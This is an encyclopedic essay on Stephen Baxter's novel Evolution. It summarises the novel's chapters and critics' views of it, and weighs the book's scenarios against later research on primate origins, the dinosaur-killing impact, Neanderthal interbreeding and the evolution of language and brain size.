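# Stephen Baxter's novel Evolution (2002): the rise of intelligence, the end of humanity and what follows

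## The novel, its author and its structure

*Evolution* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Stephen Baxter. The London publisher Gollancz released it in November 2002. It follows the primates from a shrew-like mammal living among the dinosaurs, through the human species, to a small tree-bound animal that is among the last of the line 500 million years from now. Most chapters cover a few days or years in the life of a new creature, usually a descendant of the earlier ones. People with modern minds occupy only part of the book, and their civilisation collapses about four-fifths of the way through.

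Baxter, born in Liverpool in 1957, took a degree in mathematics at Cambridge and a doctorate in engineering at Southampton. According to his official website, he taught maths and physics, worked in information technology, and has written full time since 1995. His first novel appeared in 1991, and he made his name with the Xeelee Sequence, a series about humanity's long, losing struggle in a universe dominated by far more powerful aliens. He told the magazine Lightspeed that he had no background in biology but knew how to research, by which he meant framing questions and answering them. Del Rey published the American edition of *Evolution* in February 2003. Author Wars' *Evolution*, a bibliographic record, lists it at 578 pages with a brief afterword dated May 2002.

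### The frame story and the three parts

The book has nineteen numbered chapters in three parts: "Ancestors" (eight chapters), "Humans" (eight) and "Descendants" (three). It also has a frame story, which begins in 2031. According to Deighton's *Evolution by Stephen Baxter*, the frame story appears in a prologue, an interlude between parts one and two, the last chapter of part two, and an epilogue.

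The frame story centres on Joan Useb, a palaeontologist who is 34 and heavily pregnant. *Evolution, by Stephen Baxter (2002)* (Seddon, 2008) gives the fullest account of her chapters. In the prologue she is flying by private jet to a biodiversity conference in Darwin, in northern Australia, with the primatologist Alyce Sigurdardottir and Alison Scott, a genetic engineer travelling with two daughters she has genetically enhanced. Smoke fills the sky from forest fires that now burn for months of every year, and the volcano Rabaul, in Papua New Guinea, has been causing earthquakes for two weeks. Joan organised the conference, and Carey explains in *Evolution*, a review for the New England Science Fiction Association, that her covert purpose is to start a movement that will do something effective to save the biosphere.

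During the interlude, protesters trap the delegates at Darwin airport, where one of them tells Joan about a self-copying robot that has landed on Mars. Chapter 16 covers the conference and the eruption of Rabaul. The epilogue is set eighteen years later, in 2049, when Joan and her daughter Lucy are looking after abandoned children in the Galápagos Islands.

A tooth links Joan to the other chapters. She found it as a child on a field trip to Hell Creek, Montana, with her mother, who was also a palaeontologist. It came from *Purgatorius*, a small early mammal that many researchers place near the origin of the primates. The prologue ends by jumping back 65 million years to the animal itself, a female whom the narrator calls Purga.

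Joan's name also links her to earlier characters. A woman known as Mother, who lives 60,000 years ago, receives the name Ja-ahn on her deathbed, and Seddon notes that she is the first person in the book's history to have a real name. Her descendants carry altered versions of it (Ejan, Jahna, Juna), and the series seems to lead to Joan. Seddon finds this a little suspect, since the name Joan comes from Hebrew. The earlier creatures have names only for the reader's convenience. In the British journal Vector (2011), the critic Niall Harrison writes that Baxter takes these names from the animal's scientific name, as with Purga and Noth, or from its character, as with Roamer and Dig. Purga does not name her mate, but the narrator says that if she had, she might have called him Second.

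### The episodes

The table draws mainly on Seddon's chapter-by-chapter account, with some names and places from Darlington (2012), in *Retro Book Review*.

| Chapter | Date | Place | Protagonist | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ancestors** | | | | |
| 1, 3 | 65 million years ago | Montana | Purga, a *Purgatorius* | Small mammals outlive the dinosaurs |
| 2 | 145 million years ago | Pangaea | Listener, an Ornith | Intelligence appears in dinosaurs and dies out |
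| 4 | 63 million years ago | Texas | Plesi, a squirrel-sized early primate | A mother tells her pups apart as "Strong" and "Weak" |
| 5 | 51 million years ago | Ellesmere Island, Arctic Canada | Noth, a lemur-like *Notharctus* | Primates live in groups |
| 6 | 32 million years ago | Africa and the Atlantic | Roamer, a monkey-like primate | Monkeys reach the Americas on a raft of vegetation |
| 7 | 10 million years ago | Antarctica | Dig, a lemming-like primate | Ice destroys the last dinosaurs |
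| 8 | 5 million years ago | North Africa | Capo, an ape | Apes leave the shrinking forest |
| **Humans** | | | | |
| 9 | 1.5 million years ago | Kenya | Far, a *Homo ergaster* | Hominids walk and run upright |
| 10 | 127,000 years ago | Kenya | Pebble, a Neanderthal | Separate groups trade and join forces |
| 11 | 60,000 years ago | Sahara | Mother | The modern mind arises |
| 12 | 52,000–47,000 years ago | Indonesia, Australia | Ejan and his successors | People cross the sea and kill off Australia's giant animals |
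| 13 | 31,000 years ago | Western France | Jahna | Modern humans enslave the Neanderthals |
| 14 | 9,600 years ago | Anatolia | Juna | Farming brings towns and kings |
| 15 | AD 482 | Rome, Petra | Honorius and Athalaric | An early study of fossils comes to nothing |
| 16 | 2031 | Darwin | Joan Useb | Civilisation begins to collapse |
| **Descendants** | | | | |
| 17 | Perhaps 1,000 years ahead | England | Snowy, a revived naval flyer | Surviving humans have lost speech |
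| 18 | 30 million years ahead | East Africa | Remembrance, a tree-dweller | Post-humans have split into many animal forms |
| 19 | 500 million years ahead | Montana, in New Pangaea | Ultimate | The last primates depend on a tree |

Summaries of the book disagree on a few of these details. Seddon dates the Antarctic chapter to 15 million years ago. Darlington dates it to ten million, as Carey does in effect by writing that its dinosaurs live on for 55 million years after their presumed extinction. Some accounts place Joan's conference at Rabaul, but Seddon and Darlington both place it in Darwin. The plot seems to require that distance from Rabaul, since Joan and the other delegates survive the eruption. Darlington also credits the discovery of the tooth to Alyce. The novel's first chapter, which Biblio's *Evolution* reproduces in part, supports Seddon's version but does not settle the matter.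 Its narrator remarks that Joan Useb would one day learn that Purga was a primate.

The usual figure for the book's span is 565 million years, with 65 million from Purga to the present and 500 million from the present to Ultimate. This excludes the chapter about the Orniths, a tool-using, speaking species of dinosaur that Baxter invented, because the figure measures a line of descent and the Orniths left no descendants. They live 80 million years before Purga, and TV Tropes' *Evolution* includes them to give a total of 645 million. Their chapter interrupts Purga's story, and Baxter also published it separately as a short story. Neither total covers the whole book, because the narrator sometimes goes well beyond the dated scenes to describe the formation of Purga's comet at the birth of the solar system and the destruction of the Earth.

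Baxter spreads his pages very unevenly over the novel's timespan. Darlington places the aftermath of the comet's impact 14% of the way through the book and the 2031 conference 78% of the way through. The last two chapters are set 470 million years apart. Harrison estimates that less than half of the novel deals with modern hominids, and says even this hugely over-represents their time on Earth. He suspects it may be partly a concession to readers, who want characters like themselves.

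The same narrator tells every episode, and Harrison thinks this voice does much to hold them together. The narrator explains prehistoric animals through modern comparisons (sleeping ankylosaurs stand "like parked tanks"). At some point in every episode, the narrator also describes the larger history, which no creature in the scene could know. For example, a few paragraphs after Purga hunts a moth, the reader learns that every human ever born will descend from her children.

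Harrison uses this continuity to argue with Nicholas Ruddick, whose 2009 history of prehistoric fiction ends with a discussion of *Evolution*. In Ruddick's account, writers who combine prehistory with science fiction usually fuse the two, for instance by sending a time traveller back to the Stone Age, while Baxter places one after the other, with pure prehistoric fiction up to the present day and pure science fiction after it. Harrison finds this formula tempting but limiting. It leaves out the chapters of ordinary historical fiction, and it depends on a firm break between prehistory and history, although the novel treats humans as one more kind of animal throughout. The speculation also begins before the future chapters, since part one contains talking dinosaurs.

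### How Baxter worked

Baxter told the French site ActuSF that he usually does some reading, mostly in books, until he can write an outline, and then does detailed research, which he compared to cramming for an exam. In a 2005 interview with James Palmer for the webzine *Strange Horizons*, he said that for *Evolution* he had read extensively, and had also attended a conference on human evolution and checked the manuscript with evolutionary biologists. He also admitted that his background biased him towards "physical" interpretations, such as how much energy a hominid had to find, over what he called vague speculations about her intention.

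The opening chapter shows how this preference shapes a story. Purga must eat her own body weight every day to stay warm and produce milk for her two pups. The narrator traces a food shortage to the widening of the Atlantic. As the Americas move west, volcanoes break out near North America's western coast, and their sulphur turns the rain to acid. The plants sicken, so the plant-eating dinosaurs produce poor dung, and Purga finds few insects in it. Hunger then draws her to a nest of hatching dinosaurs, where the returning mother attacks. Nobody in this sequence plans beyond the next meal. The narrator describes Purga's mind as fixed patterns of behaviour controlled by drives whose balance keeps shifting, though she does feel pleasure and fear.

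Baxter does not apply the rule strictly. Harrison finds moments of "scientifically unjustifiable humanity" in the animal chapters, but defends them as a way to show the continuity between animals and people.

Seddon, whose review cites the research literature at length, matches several episodes to published hypotheses. Juna's chapter is based on the archaeologist Colin Renfrew's theory that farmers from Anatolia spread the Indo-European languages. The "air whale" of chapter 1 is a pterosaur with a hundred-metre wingspan that feeds on insects swept up into the stratosphere. Baxter developed it from a suggestion by the palaeontologist Richard Fortey about how some creature might have lived.

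Baxter did not present the novel as established science. Seddon reports his statement that the book is not a textbook, and Darlington quotes his notes to the novel: "I hope my story is plausible". Plausibility is a looser standard than accuracy, and Baxter took some care over where he relied on it. The air whales and the Orniths leave no fossils. In Antarctica the advancing ice grinds the remains of the last dinosaurs to nothing, and in Kenya no scientist ever learns that Neanderthals lived there. A gap in the fossil record can hardly count against these inventions, though it does not support them either. His claims about how minds and societies change are more open to challenge, because there is evidence to compare them with.

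### Scientific romance and other minds

In the SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen*, the critic John Clute calls *Evolution* a "pure Scientific Romance" and suggests that it may be the finest of Baxter's later stand-alone novels. Scientific romance is the British tradition of H. G. Wells and Olaf Stapledon, which views humanity across vast spans of time. Clute also includes Arthur C. Clarke in it. He says its writers tend to think in evolutionary terms and to doubt that humanity will triumph on Earth or elsewhere. In his account, they are uneasy with the Competent Man, the capable problem-solver at the centre of much American science fiction, and they like to finish with the end of the world. They also keep their distance from their characters, and Clute compares the view in *Evolution* to that of a man studying a drop of water through a microscope.

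Baxter willingly places himself in this tradition. His 1995 novel *The Time Ships* is an authorised sequel to Wells's *The Time Machine*. In an interview in the same issue of *Vector* as Harrison's essay, he praised Wells's book as one of the first great Darwinian novels and said it made readers feel "the bleak grandeur of evolution". He has been less willing to accept the charge of pessimism. In a 1999 interview on his official website, he said that optimism and pessimism are a question of timescale, because a forecast that humanity will last five million years sounds hopeful until one remembers how much longer the universe will go on.

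The subject of the novel also grew out of Baxter's earlier attempts to write about minds unlike ours. Harrison, in an earlier review on earth.li, traces these attempts from the altered humans of *Flux* (1993) to the three Mammoth books (1999–2001), whose main characters are mammoths, and the several hominid species of *Manifold: Origin* (2001). In the 1999 interview, Baxter described the mammoth stories as an experiment in getting into the heads of "basically alien creatures", based on what is known about elephants. He let his mammoths talk, but conceded that one able to talk as people do would not be a true mammoth. In *Evolution* he mostly gives up animal speech. Apart from the Orniths, the animals of part one have no dialogue, and the narrator explains from outside what each of them can and cannot grasp. Harrison thought this worked better than the earlier books, which had tried with limited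 success to convey how other hominids would think, and he judged *Evolution* by far Baxter's most successful treatment of these themes up to that time.

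## How intelligence arises in the book

In *Evolution*, the human mind arises through a series of local emergencies, not through any creature's progress toward becoming human. Each time, the survivors pass on a body or a habit that happens to help in a later emergency. The first of these animals, Purga, contributes only her survival. By Seddon's count, she loses three mates, only one of them to the comet, and two of her three litters. One pup lives to maturity, and according to the narrator, every later primate depends on it.

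Seddon calls this "a good story but bad science". He argues that new species arise from founder populations, and that human evolution did not depend on whether one particular animal bred. He is right about that, but all humans could still descend from one *Purgatorius* female, along with a great many of her neighbours. In an interbreeding population, an animal whose line does not die out eventually becomes an ancestor of everyone. Baxter's own plot supports Seddon's point, since Purga and her pup later come to a shore where other *Purgatorius* are feeding on a dying ankylosaur, and those animals would have carried on if Purga had burned.

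### The first primate and the comet

It is doubtful that any *Purgatorius* lived in Montana at the time of the impact. The oldest confirmed remains are five teeth from the northeast of the state. In *Earliest Palaeocene purgatoriids and the initial radiation of stem primates*, Wilson Mantilla, Chester and colleagues (2021) date them to within 208,000 years after the impact, and most likely to between 105,000 and 139,000 years after it. A single poorly preserved molar once seemed older, but it came from a deposit in which material from before and after the impact had mixed.

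The same team nonetheless thinks the group originated before the impact. The five teeth belong to at least two species, each with its own dental specialisations, so their common ancestor must have lived earlier. This supports Baxter's date but not his location. Two slightly older sets of fossils from the same part of Montana, from about 25,000 and 80,000 years after the impact, contain no *Purgatorius*, although one has more than 900 specimens. Wilson Mantilla and colleagues conclude that the animals moved in from somewhere else.

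The absence of fossils is weak evidence when an animal is as small as *Purgatorius*. Brown (2026), in *Tiny teeth found in Colorado deepen the debate over primate origins*, reports that a team washed more than 8,000 pounds of sediment to find three teeth, the most southerly so far. Brown also notes that some researchers do not accept *Purgatorius* and its relatives as true primates. The ankle bones of *Purgatorius* suggest that it lived in trees, and the 2021 team speculates that the loss of forest after the impact delayed its arrival. Baxter's Purga has a burrow, which would have been safer than the trees.

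Evidence since 2002 has been mixed on whether the object that killed the dinosaurs was a comet, as it is in the novel. Seddon objected in 2008 that it must have been an asteroid, because a comet would not have left so much iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust. In March 2013 he added a note, "Baxter vindicated", linking to a BBC News report. Siraj and Loeb argued for a comet fragment in *Breakup of a long-period comet as the origin of the dinosaur extinction* (2021). A reply, *The breakup of a long-period comet is not a likely match* (2022), argued that they had underestimated how many asteroids, or overestimated how many comets, have the right composition.

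The best evidence now indicates that the Chicxulub impactor was an asteroid, not the comet Baxter describes. Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues (2024), in *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*, measured ruthenium isotopes in the debris layer at three sites and compared them with samples from five other impacts. The Chicxulub object matched a carbon-rich type of asteroid that formed beyond Jupiter, while the other five looked more like stony asteroids from nearer the Sun. Making the object an asteroid would remove the tail that lights up Purga's nights, but it would not change what the impact does to her world.

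### Company and hunger

Baxter introduces group living with Noth, a young male *Notharctus* who lives 14 million years after Purga. Noth and his sister lose their troop, join another and hibernate with it. In the 48-hour mating season that follows, Noth must beat one rival, survive a fight with a violent loner called Solo, and help the troop's dominant male drive Solo off. This requires remembering who is who, and Baxter gives the species a more powerful brain to match its social life. Seddon connects the book to the psychologist Robin Dunbar's theory that language grew out of grooming. Noth is still some way from language, and he has no theory of mind, meaning that he cannot grasp that other animals have thoughts of their own. Despite its intelligence, his species eventually loses out to rodents.

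Capo, an ape who dominates a forest troop five million years ago, has a theory of mind and makes simple tools by instinct. Over his forty years the forest has shrunk until it can no longer feed the troop. He leads about half of them across savannah and a salt pan, loses a young male to hyenas on the way, and reaches another forest, where a larger band of his own species already lives. One of his followers attacks and dies. The human line leaves the trees because of this defeat, as the rest of the group retreats into the open. There a young male named Frond cracks the thigh bone of a dead gomphothere, an extinct relative of the elephants, and discovers marrow.

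Seddon doubts that Capo, an ape who had spent his life in one patch of forest, could conceive of another. The complaint is fair, and awkward for Baxter, who prefers to explain events by energy budgets rather than intentions. But the mechanism does not depend on Capo's foresight, since hungry apes at the edge of a dying wood would wander out without a plan, and his plan fails anyway. The narrator treats climate as the main cause and describes animals and plants "as helpless as bits of flux on a great terrestrial forge", a phrase Darlington quotes.

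The primate Dig lives in Antarctica among the descendants of *Allosaurus* and *Velociraptor*. Her habitat cools and shrinks, as Capo's does later, but unlike Capo she has nowhere to walk to. Carey remarks on how grim this extinction is, with every species dying out and none evolving into something else.

Dig is also part of an objection by the critic Nicholas Whyte, who reviewed the novel for the website Infinity Plus. The chapters are supposedly linked by a single strand of DNA that ends up in Joan Useb's cells, but Whyte points out that Joan does not descend from tool-using dinosaurs, from the monkeys that crossed the Atlantic or from anything in Antarctica. Without that link, he thinks, the book becomes mostly a series of speculative essays. He is right about Joan's ancestry, but the lines that went elsewhere or died out still have some use in a book about chance, because a reader who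 saw only Joan's ancestors would see an unbroken run of successes.

### Trade between human kinds

By 1.5 million years ago, Far's people have words but no grammar, and they look after their old. When a male named Axe courts Far with a finely made hand-axe, she likes him but doesn't understand what the gift means. Baxter draws on a proposal by Marek Kohn and the archaeologist Steven Mithen that the largest hand-axes, many of them unworn and too big to be useful, served to impress mates. Far then uses ochre to fake menstruation and pass for older than she is. Seddon finds this the most speculative part of the chapter, since the good evidence for pigment use comes from much later people with larger brains.

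In the episode set 127,000 years ago, Pebble is a Neanderthal boy whose group paints vertical lines on its skin. Raiders painted with a cross-hatched pattern kill his father and most of his settlement. Capo's rivals could smell a stranger, but Seddon suggests that humans, with their weaker sense of smell, would have needed a visible badge. The narrator treats this body paint as the beginning of art, nations and war.

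As an adult, Pebble begins trading with Harpoon and Ko-Ko, two wanderers who are anatomically modern but do not yet think as modern people do. They learn each other's techniques, and Pebble and Harpoon have children. In Carey's reading, Harpoon's distant ancestors had already invented trade, and the breakthrough is active cooperation with another band. The first large result of this cooperation is that the allies use logs to swim to an island and wipe out the last *Homo erectus* living there.

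Reviewers doubted that the two kinds of human could have had children together. Carey believed that scientific opinion was against fertile unions, though it had changed more than once. Seddon was sure in 2008 that they had sex, but genetic studies had found no trace of offspring. In 2012 Darlington reported that living people carry Neanderthal genes, and later work fits Baxter's plot more closely. In *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans* (2024), Li, Comi and colleagues estimated that modern humans had contributed 2.5% and 3.7% of two Neanderthal genomes, in two separate periods. Smithsonian's *Early humans migrated out of Africa several times, DNA study suggests* dates these periods to 200,000 to 250,000 and 100,000 to 120,000 years ago. The later one begins not long after Pebble's time.

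The novel's pairing of a Neanderthal man with a modern woman also fits recent genetic evidence. In February 2026 Alexander Platt, Daniel Harris and Sarah Tishkoff published a study of Neanderthal X chromosomes, where they found a 62% relative excess of modern human ancestry, according to Science Media Centre Spain. The likeliest explanation is that most of the mixed couples were of this kind, although the researchers could not exclude demographic causes. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Matrilineal networks may be the key to understanding Neanderthal mixture*, calls the result the strongest genetic test yet showing that Neanderthals and modern humans were one biological species.

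Baxter's Kenyan setting is less plausible, because it is far outside the known Neanderthal range. *Reconstructing contact and a potential interbreeding geographical zone* describes Neanderthal fossils from a belt running from western Europe to the Altai Mountains in Siberia and south into western Asia. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) estimates that nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in people today arrived between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, much later than in the novel. Genetic evidence cannot show whether the parents traded with each other first.

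### Mother and the joined mind

Mithen's theory underlies the book's decisive step. In *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996), as Seddon explains it, he proposed that early humans had separate mental domains for dealing with other people, making tools, and knowing about animals and plants. Someone with such a mind could be expert in each domain without ever carrying an idea from one to another. The barriers between the domains later broke down, producing what Mithen called cognitive fluidity. He thought that art, religion and language all came from the domains interacting.

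In the novel, a chance mutation produces this change in one woman, Mother. Her people already think consciously about each other, but Mother thinks this way about everything else too. She wants to know why things happen and how they work, which has kept her apart from the others since childhood. When her people are starving, her curiosity leads her to invent the spear-thrower, which extends the arm and sends a spear further.

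Then her son dies. Mother has learned to explain events by asking who wanted them, so she concludes that her aunt killed the boy by unseen means. She murders the aunt and sets her son's skull on a stake. In a drought she reasons about the sky as if it were a person who might accept a gift, and she has people killed to bring rain. The rain comes after the second victim, and she had been ready to continue. The strongest idea in the chapter is that the weapon and the sacrifices have the same source, because Mother applies causal reasoning both to spears and, wrongly, to rain.

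Many of her ideas come during crippling migraines, which fits the archaeologist David Lewis-Williams's suggestion that some African rock art derives from the visual disturbances of migraine. After her son's death she develops paranoid schizophrenia. The others turn her visions into ritual and adopt her way of speaking, which becomes the first language with real syntax.

That last development is hard to reconcile with the mutation. A mutation passes only to children, yet the narrator describes a "plague of thought" that spreads quickly through the whole population. If adults could learn syntax and causal reasoning from Mother, their brains must have been nearly ready for both, and someone else might have developed them a few generations later. Specialists disagree about whether there was a sudden step. Seddon cites Mithen and Richard Klein as supporters of a late "big bang" and Stephen Oppenheimer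 as a supporter of slow accumulation. He places Baxter in between, with ochre and trade appearing long before Mother and the final change coming in her lifetime.

Carey objects to the moral history Baxter attaches to all this. When Mother's followers attack a people who live by a river, the narrator explains that those who can see the sky as a person can also decide that "some people were no more than things", and that this set a pattern for the ages to come. Carey replies that earlier episodes have already shown hominids repeatedly killing strangers. She thinks the new development is that Mother's followers treat their victims as people with knowledge, which is nearly the reverse of the narrator's claim. They first make peaceful contact to learn what the other band can do, and when they attack they spare the men with useful skills.

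The earlier chapters support Carey, with Pebble's father and the islanders among the dead. Part of Baxter's point still holds, and Carey partly makes it herself. She writes that earlier hominids did not need to dehumanise strangers because it had never occurred to them that strangers were people. Mother's followers do know this, and they need a belief that lets them kill anyway. This claim about how people justify killing is narrower than the narrator's. Carey also notes that although Baxter is hostile to Mother's religion, he has it spread because it helps believers survive.

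### Contingent, transient or both

The story so far supports the claim that intelligence depended on chance events and need not have arisen. Baxter also claims that intelligence does not last once it has arisen, and either claim could be true without the other.

The best-known case for contingency is the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989). Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed from the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, and letting it play again. In a passage quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*, he called the chance that anything like human intelligence would reappear "vanishingly small". He did not mean that evolution is merely random. The decay of one radioactive atom is pure chance, but a large lump of the same material decays quite predictably, according to a review in The New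 York Review of Books. Contingency requires small events whose effects do not average out. Frond's marrow bone might be such an event, but Purga's pup probably is not, because there were other families nearby.

Simon Conway Morris, who had worked on the same fossils, disagreed. American Scientist's *Cambrian Conflict* (1998) describes his book *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) as an assault on Gould's interpretation. He argues from convergence, the tendency of unrelated lineages to evolve similar features. Image-forming eyes may have evolved some forty times. If minds are like eyes in this respect, a replay of evolution would produce them again in some other animal.

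In chapter 2, intelligence arises among dinosaurs called Orniths, who carry whips, wear belts of woven bark and centre their culture on hunting *Diplodocus*. After an *Allosaurus* kills the mate of an Ornith named Listener during a hunt, she blames the matriarch of the *Diplodocus* herd and takes ten years to get her revenge. The matriarch's death dooms the herd, and with it the Ornith settlement. The species lasts a few thousand years. Its fate is good support for the idea that intelligence is transient, since the Orniths' skill as hunters destroys them. Their existence is harder to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is contingent. The book can't easily be read as an argument that intelligence was a single fluke, because it evolves twice on one planet, in lineages as far apart as dinosaurs and primates, which fits Conway Morris's view of evolution better than Gould's.

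Recent work on the "hard steps" model makes the Orniths more interesting. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's stable lifetime of about ten billion years. There is no obvious reason for the evolution of intelligence and the life of a star to take similar lengths of time. Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans should have appeared when the Earth was younger. He concluded that it usually takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows, so it rarely evolves at all, and evolves late when it does. The delay comes from one or more hard steps, which Carter later defined in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as steps "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ, so more steps make a late finish more likely. One of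 Carter's first two candidates was "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", which is roughly what happens to Mother.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may be no hard steps. They explain the late arrival of humans by the environment. The air has reliably held enough oxygen for people for only about the last 400 million years (9% of the Earth's history). The Orniths lived well within that period. They add that a step that seems to have happened only once need not have been improbable. Other instances may have vanished from the record, as even an early industrial civilisation might leave nothing that geologists could recognise, or the first species to take the step may have prevented others from doing so.

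Baxter's novel includes a version of each. The Orniths leave no trace, and humans eliminate their nearest rivals, first on Pebble's island and later in Ice Age France. By Joan's time humans are the only thinking species left, and they look unique partly because they eliminated those rivals. Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted Carter or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. The argument continues in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), whose title includes symbolic language as one of the bottlenecks.

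Baxter told Palmer that his gut feeling was that it is "absurd to imagine the universe is empty of mind save for us". He added that astronomers could be fairly sure there was no civilisation like ours on this side of the galaxy's core, and that whatever is out there will be very strange, perhaps with quite different goals. This does not contradict Gould, who was writing about one planet, because even if minds are very unlikely to arise on any given world, many could arise across enough worlds.

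## How humanity falls and what replaces it

Civilisation in *Evolution* falls to several disasters that arrive close together, each weakening the world before the next. By 2031 the biosphere is already failing and society is dividing. Rich parents buy their children genetic enhancement in the form of an extra chromosome, which, according to TV Tropes, leaves those children unable to breed with anyone unenhanced. Opponents of globalisation have formed a movement called Fourth World around a charismatic sect leader named Pickersgill. Carey notes that Pickersgill turns out not to exist, and that the name is cover for someone more extreme.

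Terrorists led by a young man named Elisha seize Joan Useb's conference in Darwin and release smallpox into the air. Police storm the building and kill most of the terrorists, and the rest kill themselves. Joan goes into labour as Rabaul erupts. The attack does surprisingly little harm, since doctors vaccinate the delegates in time and Joan's daughter Lucy is born safely. Kirkus Reviews introduces the terrorists in its plot summary with "to cap it all", and they seem to be one disaster more than Baxter needed. Their main effect is to break up the meeting before the movement Joan hopes for can start.

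The reviewer Darlington calls the eruption the most destructive event in 50,000 years, while another reviewer, Seddon, says it is not even the biggest eruption in human history. Both can be right, because *Homo sapiens* lived through the enormous Toba eruption in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. Eugene Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Humans thrived in South Africa through the Toba eruption*, found microscopic glass from Toba at a coastal site where people lived before, during and after the ash fell. An eruption on Rabaul's scale would therefore be unlikely to end humanity by itself. In the novel, it causes an already failing ecosystem to collapse, and wars follow across the globe, including nuclear exchanges. The narrator remarks that people found they were "just animals embedded in an ecosystem", and died back along with it.

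The primatologist Alyce Sigurdardottir thinks that a species clever enough to damage its planet might have become clever enough to save it, given "just a little more time". Nothing later in the plot tests her hope. If she is right, the fall of civilisation is largely a matter of luck, because a few more decades without an eruption at Rabaul could have changed the outcome.

It is harder to believe that nobody recovers. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing scenarios* (2022), judged that Australia, New Zealand and a few other island countries could probably keep feeding their people through a severe loss of sunlight. Baxter's story requires every such refuge to fail and the survivors' descendants to go centuries without recovering. He mostly skips this period, and the next chapter opens long after it has ended.

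### Snowy and the people without speech

Robert Wayne Snow, known as Snowy, is a Royal Navy flyer in suspended animation. He belongs to a United Nations force buried in small groups, ready to wake if an enemy invades. When the equipment revives his group, five of the twenty are alive. Their clock counts only to fifty years and has jammed at its limit. Outside they find forest, the remains of a dam, a ruined church and the street plan of a town where nothing stands above waist height. Rodents have grown as large as wolves.

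Seddon mocks the military planning, pointing out that a few dozen people with pistols would not deter an invasion, that a cheap wristwatch can keep a calendar for a century, and that somebody has stored the maps outside the chamber. These flaws don't affect the biology, but how long the team slept does. Sidewise, the cleverest of the five, guesses that at least a thousand years have passed, and Carey takes about a thousand years as the time in which people lost speech. Other clues point to a much longer sleep. According to TV Tropes, the constellations have visibly changed, which would take tens of thousands of years for most of them, and wolf-sized rodents would probably need longer still to evolve. But a recognisable church probably would not last that long in wet English woodland. Baxter leaves the date open, and no single date fits everything the team sees.

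Ahmed, the senior officer, wants to rebuild civilisation, but the crops have gone and nobody in the group knows how to make basic tools and materials from scratch. The plan also depends on Moon, the only woman, who has not agreed to it. She feels threatened, above all by a young pilot named Bonner, and disappears. Niall Harrison, in *Vector*, admires how neatly she ends the theorising about repopulation by leaving. Ahmed falls ill with mercury poisoning from fish, the others separate, and Snowy spends the rest of his life following a band of small, hairy people who cannot talk. Sidewise has named one of them Weena, after the gentle girl in Wells's *The Time Machine*.

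These people probably descend from children who ran wild in the sewers during the collapse. With no adults to teach them, they lost speech. Their brains then shrank over the generations because they used a great deal of energy and no longer brought enough benefit. This follows from the earlier chapters, where, as Harrison stresses, primate brains grow to meet the demands of social life. It also suits Baxter's preference for explanations based on energy. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, estimated that at its peak in early childhood the brain uses about two-thirds of the body's resting energy.

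### Could people lose language?

Seddon doubts it, because if Noam Chomsky is right that the capacity for language is innate, a group of children could develop a language without inheriting one. He points to pidgins, the makeshift codes people use when they share no language, which grow into full languages called creoles. He argues that any group able to survive for a thousand years would need to talk, and that a crude code would soon grow into something better.

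The best real test comes from Nicaragua, where until the 1970s deaf people had little contact with each other and most used only gestures they had worked out with their families. In 1977 a new school in Managua brought about fifty deaf children together. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish, but the children developed a sign language of their own. For *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004), Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked thirty signers who had joined the community at different times to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans gestured the rolling and the descent in one movement. Signers who had joined later usually used two signs, one for rolling and one for going down, much as spoken languages use separate words. Nobody had taught them to do this, and each new group of young children had made the language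 more systematic.

This is strong evidence against Baxter, whose wild children also lived in groups. Some of it supports him, though, because the family gestures used before 1977 never became a full language, and people who first encounter a language late in childhood seldom master its grammar. A generation of scattered orphans might therefore grow up with very little speech. But their children would grow up together and, if they followed the Nicaraguan pattern, would begin to rebuild language. Speechlessness would last only if something kept young children apart in every generation, and the people Snowy follows live in a colony.

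The narrator's account of Mother also makes the loss harder to accept. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Evolution Quotes*, the narrator says that Mother had "discovered, not invented," the basic structure of the sentence. If that structure was there to be discovered, the sewer children could have discovered it again.

### Could the brain shrink?

Baxter's idea that our descendants could evolve smaller brains is better supported, thanks to a fossil found after he wrote the book. Peter Brown and colleagues described *Homo floresiensis*, an island species about a metre tall, in *A new small-bodied hominin from the Late Pleistocene of Flores, Indonesia* (2004). Its brain measured roughly 400 cubic centimetres, around the size of a chimpanzee's. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as many researchers think, its lineage lost about half its brain volume. Some others think it descended from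 an earlier, smaller-brained hominin, in which case it lost much less.

Even on the first view, the Flores case supports only part of the story. The island's small people still made stone tools, and their ancestors had far longer to change than Snowy's contemporaries, who had a thousand years, or about forty generations. In *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* (2024), Yousuke Kaifu and colleagues described an adult arm bone from 700,000 years ago that was already tiny. The oldest known tools on the island are about a million years old, which leaves some 300,000 years for the body to shrink. There is no early skull to date the change in the brain.

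Seddon also objects that survivors of a collapse would need all their wits. Research on recent human brains offers him some indirect support. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) argued that brains had shrunk over the past 3,000 years because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others. If so, the end of civilisation ought to favour larger brains. But Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such reduction, so the shrinkage may not have happened.

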